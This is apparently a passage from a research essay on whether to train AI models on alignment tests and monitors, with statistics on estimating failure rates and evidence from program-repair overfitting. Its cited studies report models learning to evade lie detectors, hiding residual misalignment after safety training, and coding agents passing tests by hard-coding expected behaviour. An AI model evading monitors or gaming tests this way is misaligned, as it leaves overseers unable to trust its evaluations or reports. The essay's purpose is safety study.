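Training on a worse test loses less evidence. MacDermott grants that if 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, rejection raises the chance of alignment to only 2%. Training on that test does better if it raises the base rate above 2%, even if passing it then provides no evidence of alignment.

The likelihood ratio can fall below 1. Suppose the test asks a model to list its own mistakes and rewards short lists. A deceptive model passes by reporting nothing, while an honest model with a few small faults may fail because it reports them. If half of the aligned models and all of the misaligned ones pass, a developer who keeps only passing models is more likely to end up with a misaligned model than one who keeps the first model trained.

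The comparison also depends on the developer's budget. The 50% figure assumes that the developer can keep discarding models until one passes. A company that can afford only three training runs, and will ship the third model even if it fails the test, ends up with an aligned model about 23% of the time. A company that can afford only one run can't reject any model, so its figure is 10%. When a company can afford so few runs, training on the test is worthwhile even if it improves the base rate much less, although the company will know less about the model it ships.

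### Whether training removes the fault or hides it

Clymer (2025), in *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, gives a reason to expect the base rate to rise. A model may need new abilities to get better at hiding misbehaviour in general. In Clymer's experience, acquiring new abilities takes many training steps, but changing a model's tendencies may take only a few examples. If so, training on caught misbehaviour would remove the tendency to misbehave before the model learned to conceal it.

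This conflicts with MacDermott's assumption that a misaligned model that passes is always a small change away. Both views could be right, but about different tests. If a model can pass just by recognising a telltale phrase, it has almost nothing to learn. It is harder to learn to behave well in new situations whenever someone might be watching. Clymer proposed an experiment to distinguish these cases. Researchers would take a model that often misbehaves in "deployment" and rarely in "testing", train it on the few failures they catch in testing, and count how often it still misbehaves in deployment. They would then repeat this with deployment settings that are increasingly hard for the model to tell apart from tests.

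*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes work by FAR, a safety research group, on training language models against a lie detector that reads their internal activity. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when training kept the model close to an honest starting point, they lied less than 25% of the time. This makes it hard to set a simple rule for when to train on a detector, because a good detector is the most likely to make the model honest but also the most valuable to keep as an independent test.

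*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a case in which training reduced a fault but left more of it than the standard test questions showed. The researchers first trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code, which makes models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and its misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to nearly zero. When they added an instruction that resembled the original coding data, the model still gave a substantial share of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. The further training had reduced misalignment in that setting too, but a developer who relied on the standard questions would have thought the fault was gone. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) warns that repeated rounds of safety training can overfit in this way to the evaluations that found the failures,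 and may even teach a model to hide its misalignment.

### Retrying when all the ideas share a flaw

Rejection also has a weakness. The 50% figure assumes that each new idea has a 10% chance of working, regardless of what happened to earlier ideas. Suppose instead that alignment is either easy or hard, with a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none do. A randomly chosen idea still has a 10% chance of working, and the test is as good as before.

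If the developer keeps retrying, some model will eventually pass in either kind of world, because one misaligned model in ten passes the test. An eventual pass is therefore no evidence about which world the developer is in, and rejecting the models that fail leaves the chance that the chosen model is aligned at 10%. Where no idea works, finding a model that passes takes ten runs on average.

The number of failures before the pass, however, is very informative. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%, as in MacDermott's example. If the first fails and the second passes, the results cancel out and the chance is 10%. If the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1%. A developer who announces only that the final model passed therefore leaves out the most important number, which is how many models failed before it.

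Real lists of ideas lie between these extremes. Most of the ideas come from the same research community, and many training runs differ only in a few settings, so one failure should lower a developer's confidence in the remaining ideas, though it is hard to say by how much. If the model failed because of a known bug in the data, its failure is weak evidence about a run without the bug.

*we need 3rd party training run assessments*, an essay from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks developers to log what they saw at each decision during training and what they did next, and to show these logs to outside reviewers. When a model begins to exploit flaws in its scoring, for example, its developer can fix the scoring and restart from an earlier point, or add training data meant to overwrite the behaviour. Each response may be reasonable, but the essay argues that together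 they form an optimisation process, which can produce a model that only looks good on the developer's measures. The essay admits that nobody yet knows how much of this optimisation pressure is acceptable, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out without such logs.

A good test can help find out which training ideas work, as well as select a model. The reply to MacDermott recommends using it this way on cheap, disposable runs. Suppose that one idea in ten always produces aligned models and the other nine never do. An idea whose first model passes has a 50% chance of being the good one. If the developer trains a second model with the same idea and it passes too, the chance rises to 90%. The 90% figure assumes that the two passes are independent evidence. If an idea happens to train models to give the answers needed to pass, its models will pass every time, and a second pass shows only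 that the idea produces consistent results.

MacDermott agrees that developers in ordinary machine learning rarely use validation only to reject models, because they also use the scores of earlier attempts to choose what to try next. He thinks the resulting overfitting is much less of a problem in practice than training on the test directly. How quickly this overfitting builds up depends partly on the size of the test and how often developers reuse it.

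### Which measures to keep out of training

Most developers have more than one test, so they can train on some and hold others back. Suppose a developer has two tests that make mistakes independently, each with a likelihood ratio of nine. If the developer holds both back and rejects any model that fails either, they get an aligned model 90% of the time, after an average of 11 runs. Now suppose the developer trains on one test, so that every model passes it, and uses only the other to reject models.

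| Base rate after training on one test | Chance that a model passing the other is aligned | Expected runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no improvement) | 50% | 5.6 |
| 25% | 75% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 90% | 2 |

Training on one test is reasonable here if it improves the base rate a lot, since the developer needs fewer runs and still has a second test as a check. But the table holds only if the second test works as well as it did before, and training on one measure can weaken another that the developer held back.

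Researchers spent part of 2026 arguing about where to draw the line, and much of the argument concerned two measures that might reveal what causes a model's behaviour. One is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The other is the model's internal activity, which researchers can read with tools such as probes, small classifiers that check for signs of behaviour such as deception.

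In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues against treating a model's internal activity as off limits in training. He says all training optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the desired behaviour. By convention, developers accept this for a model's outputs but frown on it for the chain of thought. Nanda sees no fundamental reason for the difference and thinks experiments should determine which measures stay reliable when used in training. Internal measures might also help developers specify things that outputs do not show, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

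Bronson Schoen, another safety researcher, replied that the important thing is to have a held-out detector, meaning one that isn't used in training. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can, at least in theory, check the internal activity. A developer who trains on the internal activity has no deeper level left to check. Schoen also worried about the burden of proof, because he expects companies to use any technique that helps their products until someone shows that it hides misbehaviour.

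Nanda answered that "model internals" covers many tools, and that breaking one need not break the rest. A developer who trains against a fixed probe can probably fit a new one to the finished model. He was more worried about refitting the probe every hundred steps or so during training, since this might produce a model that no probe works on. He also doubted that developers would lose much at present by training against internal measures, because he does not trust any existing lie detector. That weakens the case for saving these measures as a final test, but by the arithmetic above it also weakens the case for using them to reject models.

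Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took a firmer position in a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. He agreed that no deep principle allows training on behaviour and forbids training on the chain of thought. But he insisted that developers need *some* held-out test of what a model is really thinking, and that they must not train on it or on "anything remotely similar to it". He considered the chain of thought the best candidate, and would prefer to have several such tests.

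The essay's author partly agreed, but worried that if developers never train on anything like high-stakes reasoning, they may not get good reasoning when the stakes are high. The author added that parents rarely avoid teaching a child how to behave in some situation just to find out later whether the other lessons carried over. Another commenter answered that giving up the held-out test entirely would be an emergency measure, and that developers should describe it as one. The parenting analogy seems weak, because parents see a child in thousands of situations they never prepared the child for, so they get held-out tests without having to withhold any lessons.

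The essay also suggests a gentler way to use a measure that has detected misbehaviour. A developer could have a second model describe in general terms what went wrong, turn that description into a principle, and train the original model on the principle instead of penalising the behaviour. This is close to independent revision, and it gives the model less information about how the detector works. The author expects it to produce less hidden misbehaviour than a plain penalty, but presents this as a judgement, not a finding.

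*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives an example of using separate measures to develop, select and evaluate training methods. The researchers had AI agents invent methods to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five public benchmarks without seeing the test questions. The researchers hid a further benchmark from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They saved a third measure, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations, for the end and did not use it to select anything.

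The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and the chosen methods did better in the audit for almost every fault and conversation length. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The audit is the cleanest evidence because Chen and colleagues had already used the hidden benchmark to make a choice. The scores the agents optimised are the least reliable, because each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods and probably owed some of its lead to luck.

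Keeping a measure out of training also takes care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models. OpenAI has also reported accidentally grading chains of thought, and Redwood Research, which reviewed that report, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

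Redwood Research estimates that reading 100 random examples of what the reward system received would probably have revealed the 8% error. If the examples are independent, the chance of missing it is about one in 4,000. An earlier Anthropic error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same check would have missed it at least 99% of the time.

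## How to estimate the remaining failure rate after a repair

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests, drawn at random from the inputs a model receives in use, and 20 of them fail. The developer trains the model on those 20 until it handles them all, then reruns the 10,000 tests and gets no failures. The old model's failure rate was about 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.12% to 0.31%. The rerun doesn't show that the new rate is close to zero, because a model that had only memorised the 20 inputs would also pass it and still fail on about 0.2% of new inputs. In the odds formula, those 20 passes have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so they show only that the model learned to handle the inputs it was trained on.

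The other 9,980 tests are more useful, provided the developer has not trained on them or used them to choose between repairs. They are a random sample of the inputs the old model handled correctly, so rerunning them measures how often the repair broke something that used to work. If none fails, the rate of new failures is probably below about 0.03%. But the rerun doesn't measure how many of the old model's undiscovered failures remain, and in the worst case all of them do. Adding the upper limits for old and new failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the new model fails on less than about 0.35% of inputs, which is worse than the estimate for the old model.

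### Zero failures in n fresh tests

To claim more, the developer needs fresh tests: inputs from the same source that played no part in the repair. If the new model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result one time in twenty:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

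Statisticians call this the rule of three. With one failure in $n$ tests, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

| Claim about the new failure rate, at 95% confidence | Fresh tests if none fails | Fresh tests if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2% (the old model's estimated rate) | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 0.02% | 15,000 | 24,000 |
| Below 0.001% | 300,000 | 470,000 |

The developer should choose the number of tests and the number of permitted failures before testing begins, because extending a test whenever it goes badly makes a model more likely to pass when it shouldn't. A test that permits no failures is also hard to pass, since a model needs a true failure rate about 28 times lower than the claimed rate to have a 90% chance of passing.

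The bound assumes that the tests are independent. Even small departures from this assumption can have a large effect, as Salako and Muhammad note in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines reliability claims without that assumption. If 3,000 prompts are rewordings of 100 templates, they may be worth little more than 100 independent tests, which would put the bound nearer 3% than 0.1%. The bound also holds only for inputs like those tested, so a sample of ordinary requests gives no bound on how often an attacker will succeed.

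### Whether tests passed before a fix still count

In the 1990s, a company operating a nuclear reactor offered to show by testing that the software in its main protection system failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, asked what should happen if a demand fails and engineers fix the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired system as new and repeat the same test. This ignores the evidence from the failure, and if the test is repeated after every failure, the system will eventually pass even if no fault is ever fixed. Supporters of the proposal thought it was cautious because it also gave no credit for earlier successes.

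Littlewood and Wright keep a running total instead. They start by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely and assume the fix leaves the rate unchanged. The system then needs 4,602 demands in total if there are no failures, 6,635 if there is one and 8,402 if there are two. After a failure on demand 1,000, the repaired system must therefore pass another 5,635 demands, more than the original test required. But after a failure on demand 4,602, it needs only another 2,033.

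They preferred to state the requirement as a prediction, such as a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. The test then requires a total of 4,602 demands with no failures, 9,229 with one and 13,855 with two, so each failure adds slightly more than one full test, whenever it happens. The expected failure rate after $j$ failures in $N$ demands is $(j+1)/(N+2)$, so $N$ has to grow roughly in proportion to $j+1$ to keep that rate constant.

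If the developer with 20 failures in 10,000 tests keeps a running total, claiming a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence would take about 29,000 tests in all, or about 19,000 more without a failure. If the developer ignored the old record, about 3,000 new tests without a failure would be enough.

Littlewood and Wright argue that a fix should get no credit because a single fault may have contributed almost nothing to the failure rate. They admit that their assumption is not the worst case, since a bad fix can introduce a new fault of any size. Both points apply to neural networks, but patching a program usually changes a few lines, whereas training on 20 failures can change every weight. The old test record is therefore a poorer guide to the new model, and it seems better to count only fresh tests and require more of them on each retry. Angluin's schedule for random samples does this.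 To support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, with a 5% risk of ever accepting a bad model, the first attempt takes about 3,700 tests, and each further attempt takes about 700 more than the last. A long run of failed repairs is still evidence that the team's next repair will be poor, and only a Bayesian calculation takes that into account.

Such calculations depend on what the assessor believed beforehand. Salako and Muhammad ask the assessor only for the probability that the failure rate lies in each of a few ranges, then use the most pessimistic prior consistent with those answers. In one of their examples, this raises the required number of demands from 4,602 to 46,861. After one or more failures, the required totals are about five to seven times Littlewood and Wright's.

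Sometimes no amount of testing is enough to guarantee a low risk of failure. Suppose the assessor uses three ranges of failure rate: nearly perfect, somewhat worse but below one in 1,000, and everything above that. After a single failure, the most pessimistic reading of the lowest range is a rate of zero, which the failure has ruled out, and the most pessimistic reading of the middle range is a rate of exactly one in 1,000. The guaranteed chance of surviving another 1,000 demands can never exceed $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, however many successes follow.

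Tests from before the repair are stronger evidence about the new failure rate if there is independent reason to think that the repair helped. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites work on claims of this kind, where a new system seems to improve on the one it replaces. In the simplest version, a developer who is 95% sure that the old rate was below 0.29%, and 95% sure that the repair did not raise it, can be at least 90% sure that the new rate is below 0.29%.

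### Failure types nobody has found

Suppose engineers sort the 20 failures by cause. One cause accounts for nine of them, another for five, and six causes appear once each. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of causes seen once by the number of tests. Here, it gives an estimated chance of 6/10,000, or 0.06%, that the next test of the old model will expose a failure with a cause nobody has seen.

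If the repair removed all eight known causes and broke nothing, the new model should fail on about 0.06% of inputs. If it fixed only the 20 inputs themselves, the rate should still be about 0.2%.

The estimate works because rare types that happen to appear once are a guide to rare types that happen not to appear. A type with probability $p_i$ turns up exactly once in $n$ tests with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding over all types and dividing by $n$ gives the average value of the estimate, and it is very close to the average chance of meeting an unseen type next:

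$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}.$$

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend the estimate for decisions about releasing software because it errs on the high side, though it does so only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 user encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of samples.

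Formal guarantees are also weak at low failure rates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates one for independent random samples. With 10,000 samples, the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the true rate at 95% confidence, which is useless when the estimate is 0.06%. Treating the six one-off causes as a Poisson count gives a rough but more useful range of 0.02% to 0.13%.

The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort the failures. It is zero if they decide that all 20 have the same cause, and 0.2%, the whole of the old failure rate, if they decide that every failure is unique. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports this problem from applying the estimate to short text items. With a fine grouping, nearly every item was its own type, so the estimated chance of finding a new type stayed near 100% however many items the researchers collected.

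Red-team results can't be used for this estimate, because it depends on how often each type of failure turns up under random sampling. If an attacker finds a weakness and then tries five variants of it, no type appears only once, so the estimate is zero even if many other weaknesses exist. An attacker paid only for new weaknesses reports each type once, which pushes the estimate up. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that a bug list with one entry per bug also pushes it up.

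Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, used the estimate with a fuzzer, a program that tests software on generated inputs. The fuzzer built new inputs from interesting earlier ones, so its samples weren't independent. Böhme still found that the estimates became more accurate as tests accumulated, over a combined 8.2 months of runs on six programs. That is encouraging for automated red-teaming, but the estimate measures the fuzzer's chance of finding something new, which may be very different from a user's.

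A repair can also uncover failures that an earlier failure was hiding. If an agent always stopped at a faulty first step, nobody knows what it does at the second. These hidden failures can affect only users who used to hit the first fault, so in the running example they could add as much as 0.14 percentage points to the 0.06%.

### How a test set wears out

Fresh tests cost money, so developers reuse old ones. For a single model that the developer chose without looking at the test set, a standard bound on the gap between its score on $n$ random test items and its true success rate is

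$$\Pr(\text{gap} \ge \tau) \le 2e^{-2\tau^2 n}.$$

If the developer chooses a list of $k$ models in advance, the chance that any of them has a gap this large is at most $k$ times the chance for a single model. The error therefore grows very slowly with $k$.

It can grow much faster if each result influences what the developer tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain this by counting the possible histories of answers. After $b$ yes-or-no answers, there are $2^b$ histories, each of which might have led to a different model, and the bound has to hold for all of them. For 10,000 test items and 95% confidence, the error bounds are as follows.

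| Models tested | All chosen in advance | Each chosen after yes-or-no results on the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 18.7 points |

Dwork and colleagues also demonstrated this danger using 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new examples. They kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples because those examples had helped to choose its attributes.

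Their remedy, a procedure called Thresholdout, puts a program between the developer and the held-out data. When the developer requests a score, the program compares the training and held-out scores. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the two roughly agree. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. The number of requests it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%.

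These results help little when there are few failures to test on. With ten held-out failures and one model, the same bound allows an error of up to 43 percentage points. Choosing the highest-scoring of many repair methods also tends to overstate its success rate, because the top score is partly luck. If a developer compares 150 methods on 50 held-out failures, and each method really fixes half of all such failures, the best score will typically be nearly 70%. With 5,000 held-out failures, it would be about 52%.

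### How much reuse has hurt in practice

Repeated use of large benchmarks has done less damage than the theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two image collections that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. Accuracy fell on the new images, but it fell less for later models, which had had more opportunity to adapt to the old tests. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that models designed before ImageNet existed showed a similar drop, so overuse of the test is unlikely to explain it. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) compared public and final rankings in 120 online competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, expresses deep surprise at these findings.

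Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect by training 36,000 models and choosing settings such as the learning rate on either separate validation data or the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on one image benchmark and by up to about 1.6 points on smaller tasks. The rankings barely changed. On the two image benchmarks, both methods picked the same settings in over 40% of runs, so using the test set made no difference in those runs. However, each search tried only 30 settings, drawn at random without using earlier results. A developer who studies every failure before choosing the next repair is much closer to the adaptive case.

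*Training* on test items is far more damaging. When Fregonara and colleagues did this as a check, their models scored between 98.9% and 100% on every task. Such leaks also happen in practice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that a public model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, could write out 96% of the problems in a coding benchmark, with reference solutions, when its prompt contained none of them. Marking every leaked item wrong cut the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last of four models. This drop overstates how much the leaks raised its score, since the model could presumably have solved some of those items anyway.

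The researchers also gave two agents 89 familiar coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code. Success rates fell by 13.3 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 15.8 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, perhaps partly because the altered tasks were harder. A more telling sign was that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions for writing a harmony in the style of Bach, included four vocal ranges that appeared in the hidden test but nowhere in the task.

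Direct repair deliberately trains a model on test items, so the reassuring studies of reusing test items do not apply to the failures a developer trains on. Those studies are relevant to failures the developer uses only to choose between repairs, mainly when there are thousands of such failures.

### Splitting failures by cause

A developer who wants to train on some failures and test on others might split them at random. In the running example, a random split into two tens would put the nine failures with the same cause on both sides nearly every time. The chance that they all land on one side is about one in 8,000. The held-out half would then mostly measure whether the model handles new instances of causes it has trained on. To find out whether the repair reaches other causes, the developer has to keep each cause together. (OpenAI has split attacks by strength, which tests whether a repair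 carries over between weaker and stronger attacks.)

A reasonable procedure might run as follows.

1. Before any repair, record how each failure came to light. Keep random tests, user complaints and red-team attacks apart, since only random tests give a failure rate.
2. Ask someone who will not work on the repair to group the failures by cause. Changing one feature of an input at a time can help: if removing the same feature makes two failures disappear, they probably belong together. When in doubt, merge the groups, because a wrongly divided group leaks training material into the test.
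3. Assign whole groups at random to training, to a development set for comparing repairs, or to a final test. A fault too dangerous to leave alone goes into training whatever the draw, and the developer gives it up as a test.
4. Keep the development and final groups away from everyone who writes training data, and from any model that generates it. Search the finished training data for close copies.
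5. After training, rerun the repaired failures to check that the training worked, and the old passes to check for new faults. Use the development groups to choose a repair, then run the final groups once.
6. Run fresh random tests to estimate the failure rate, and report the number of rejected repairs along with the result.
7. If a final group fails and the developer trains on it, move it permanently to the training set and replace it with newly discovered causes.

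The sample size for the final test is closer to the number of *causes* than to the number of failures. With four held-out causes and no failures, the exact form of the zero-failure bound still allows the repair to miss up to 53% of similar causes, and with ten it allows up to 26%. These figures apply only if the held-out causes are typical of the undiscovered ones, which are probably rarer and may be harder to fix.

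## Experiments with program repair and formally verified networks

Automatic program repair tools patch a faulty program's code until it passes its tests, and each failing test is a counterexample. A patch can overfit, as a network can, by passing the tests that guided the search and still being wrong. Overfitting is easier to measure in patches than in networks because researchers can judge a patch with a second, independent test suite and read it to see what it does.

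### Patches that pass one test suite and fail another

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) tested two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, on 998 faulty versions of six short C programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. The tools searched for patches by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the same program. Each assignment had two test suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements. The researchers generated the other, mostly with an automatic tool, so that it exercised every branch of a correct solution.

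GenProg found a patch for 60% of the programs it tried to repair, and TrpAutoRepair for 57%, when given all or part of the instructor's test suite. The median patch from either tool passed every test used to build it, but only 75% of the held-out suite. Some programs had failed many held-out tests before repair, so a patch with that score could still be an improvement. But when a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them.

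One of the student programs was supposed to return the median of three numbers. It failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second, as in (8, 2, 6). Using the generated suite, GenProg produced a patch that returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. The patch passed all six tests because only one of them, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than its first, and its median is the third number. On the instructor's suite, the patch fixed (8, 2, 6) but broke (6, 2, 8) and (8, 6, 2).

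With a different random seed, the same tool and tests produced a patch that returns the third number only when neither of the others is the median. This patch is correct for every input. The program's equality checks, which Smith and colleagues call incorrect, are harmless because if two of the three numbers are equal, that value is the median. Both patches pass all six tests, so a developer would get one or the other by chance.

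Smith and colleagues found that a better training suite reduced overfitting. Patches built with more of the instructor's tests did better on the held-out suite, and patches built with the instructor's tests generalised much better than those built with the generated tests. Stripping each patch down to its essential changes did not reduce overfitting, and letting several patches for the same program vote on the output made little difference.

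The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed, but not the tests themselves, and their final versions often failed tests in the other suite. The difference between their fixes and the tools' patches was not statistically significant.

### Why rejecting wrong patches does not supply right ones

On larger programs, the early results were much worse than they first appeared. GenProg's developers had reported fixing 55 of 105 defects in real C software. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found a correct patch for only two. For 37 of the 55, none of the patches gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some test scripts checked only that the program exited without signalling an error, so a program could pass with the wrong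 output or no output.

Of the 110 GenProg patches that did pass a proper check, 104 amounted to deleting some functionality. Removing a misbehaving feature is an easy way to make a failing test pass when few other tests use that feature. Qi and colleagues built a tool, Kali, that could only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for three of the defects.

They then reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly, with the scripts corrected and new tests that exposed the fault in each wrong patch. This is one round of a CEGIS loop. GenProg found no patches, which in the finite version of the loop would prove that no candidate meets the specification. GenProg searches at random and may have missed some correct patches, but there were few to find. A later tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches were in GenProg's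 search space. The counterexamples eliminated every wrong patch, but they couldn't add a correct patch to a search space that lacked one.

A larger search space also brings in more wrong patches. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined 16 search spaces and typically found at most one correct patch per defect, while wrong patches that passed every test were usually orders of magnitude more common. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1,988 passing patches from another tool, of which reviewers labelled only 83 correct. In the sketching example, by contrast, two inputs left only one possible constant. A tool that stops at the first passing patch can do worse with a larger search space, because it is more likely to reach a wrong patch first.

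Generating more tests does not reliably produce correct repairs. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, a 2017 study of 224 Java bugs, found that extra generated tests often changed the patch but rarely turned an incorrect one into a correct one. Wu and colleagues report that Opad, a tool that looks for crashes and memory errors, rejected 321 of 427 patches that reviewers had labelled as overfitting, but building it into a repair tool led to only one more correct repair.

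Part of the difficulty is that someone has to decide the right output for each new test. If a generator copies the expected output from the faulty program, the test may enforce the behaviour that needs to change. Extra tests also take time the tool could spend trying other patches.

A more systematic search does not avoid overfitting either. In *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, Le, Thung and colleagues found it in tools that work out what the code must do and then construct a patch to match. Those tools still infer the requirements from a limited set of tests.

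### Patches written by language models

A language model can read the bug report and the surrounding code, so it has more information than the tests provide. Most recent studies measure how well this works on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem, and the benchmark checks its fix with tests the model has not seen.

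*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) had models write both patches and tests for 449 of these problems, then ran the benchmark's hidden tests on the patches that passed the models' tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran the rest of each project's tests on patches that had passed the benchmark, because the benchmark runs only the test files that the human fix changed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) wrote stronger tests for the benchmark and ran them on patches from the 30 leading agents.

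| Source of the patches | Patches that passed at first | Stricter check | Share that then failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229, on tests the model wrote | The benchmark's hidden tests | 21.8% |
| GPT-4o | 176, on tests the model wrote | The benchmark's hidden tests | 33.0% |
| Three agents | 877, on the benchmark's tests | All of the developers' tests | 7.8% |
| Thirty leading agents | 11,041, on the benchmark's tests | Strengthened tests | 19.8% |

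These rates come from different patches and checks, so they don't show which system overfits most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are also old models, and newer ones may do much better.

Yu and colleagues used a counterexample loop to strengthen the test suite. A language model wrote patches that were wrong but passed the existing tests, and another step generated tests to reject them. In one problem, a program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. The new test used a number, so those patches failed. Under the strengthened tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

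Stronger tests can also reject good patches. Wu and colleagues report that an inspection before the main evaluation found new tests tied to details of the human fix in 53 of the 500 problems. They revised or removed these tests, but some valid patches may still be among the 2,184 that failed. The 19.8% is therefore the share of patches that failed the stronger tests, which may differ from the share that were wrong.

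It is often hard to tell whether a patch is wrong. Wang and colleagues generated tests showing that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the human fix on at least one input. They inspected 77 of these patches and judged 22 certainly incorrect, four correct and 51 uncertain. In an earlier experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches and agreed unanimously on only 118. A project's requirements often don't cover the input in question, so there may be no right answer.

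Ahmed and colleagues also measured what happens when a model revises its patch to pass a test, which is close to comparing rejection with direct repair.

- **Passed without revision:** Of the 229 Claude patches that passed the generated test at the first attempt, 78% also passed the hidden tests.
- **Passed after revision:** The model then revised the 220 patches that had failed, using the generated test and its error messages, for up to 15 rounds. Only 22 came to pass, and just eight of those (36%) passed the hidden tests.

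A pass was much weaker evidence after revision than before it, as expected from the arithmetic on training against a test. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the revised patches were for harder problems, where the first attempt had failed. Revision still produced a net gain of five solved problems, after subtracting the one patch of the eight that had already passed the hidden tests and two other patches that went from passing them to failing.

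Withholding the generated test from the model didn't help much, evidently because a learner can fit a test it hasn't read if it can keep trying. When the model learned only that its patch had failed, 14 patches eventually passed the generated test, but eight of those failed the hidden tests. The students who overfitted had also seen only their scores.

Overfitting was less common when the model revised its code against the benchmark's own tests, which are much better than generated ones. Even then, 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke existing features.

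More capable agents may find less obvious ways to pass. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents asked to build a software library. When they had access to the tests while working, they passed them by writing the expected behaviour straight into a throwaway demonstration, leaving the library unused or missing. Without the tests, they stopped taking this shortcut but still didn't build the complete library.

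### Ways to remove a counterexample from a network

A proof of correctness removes some of the doubt about a repair. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes agents that repaired compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, and updated their correctness proofs to match. The agents fixed every defect that the researchers' tests and code audits had detected.

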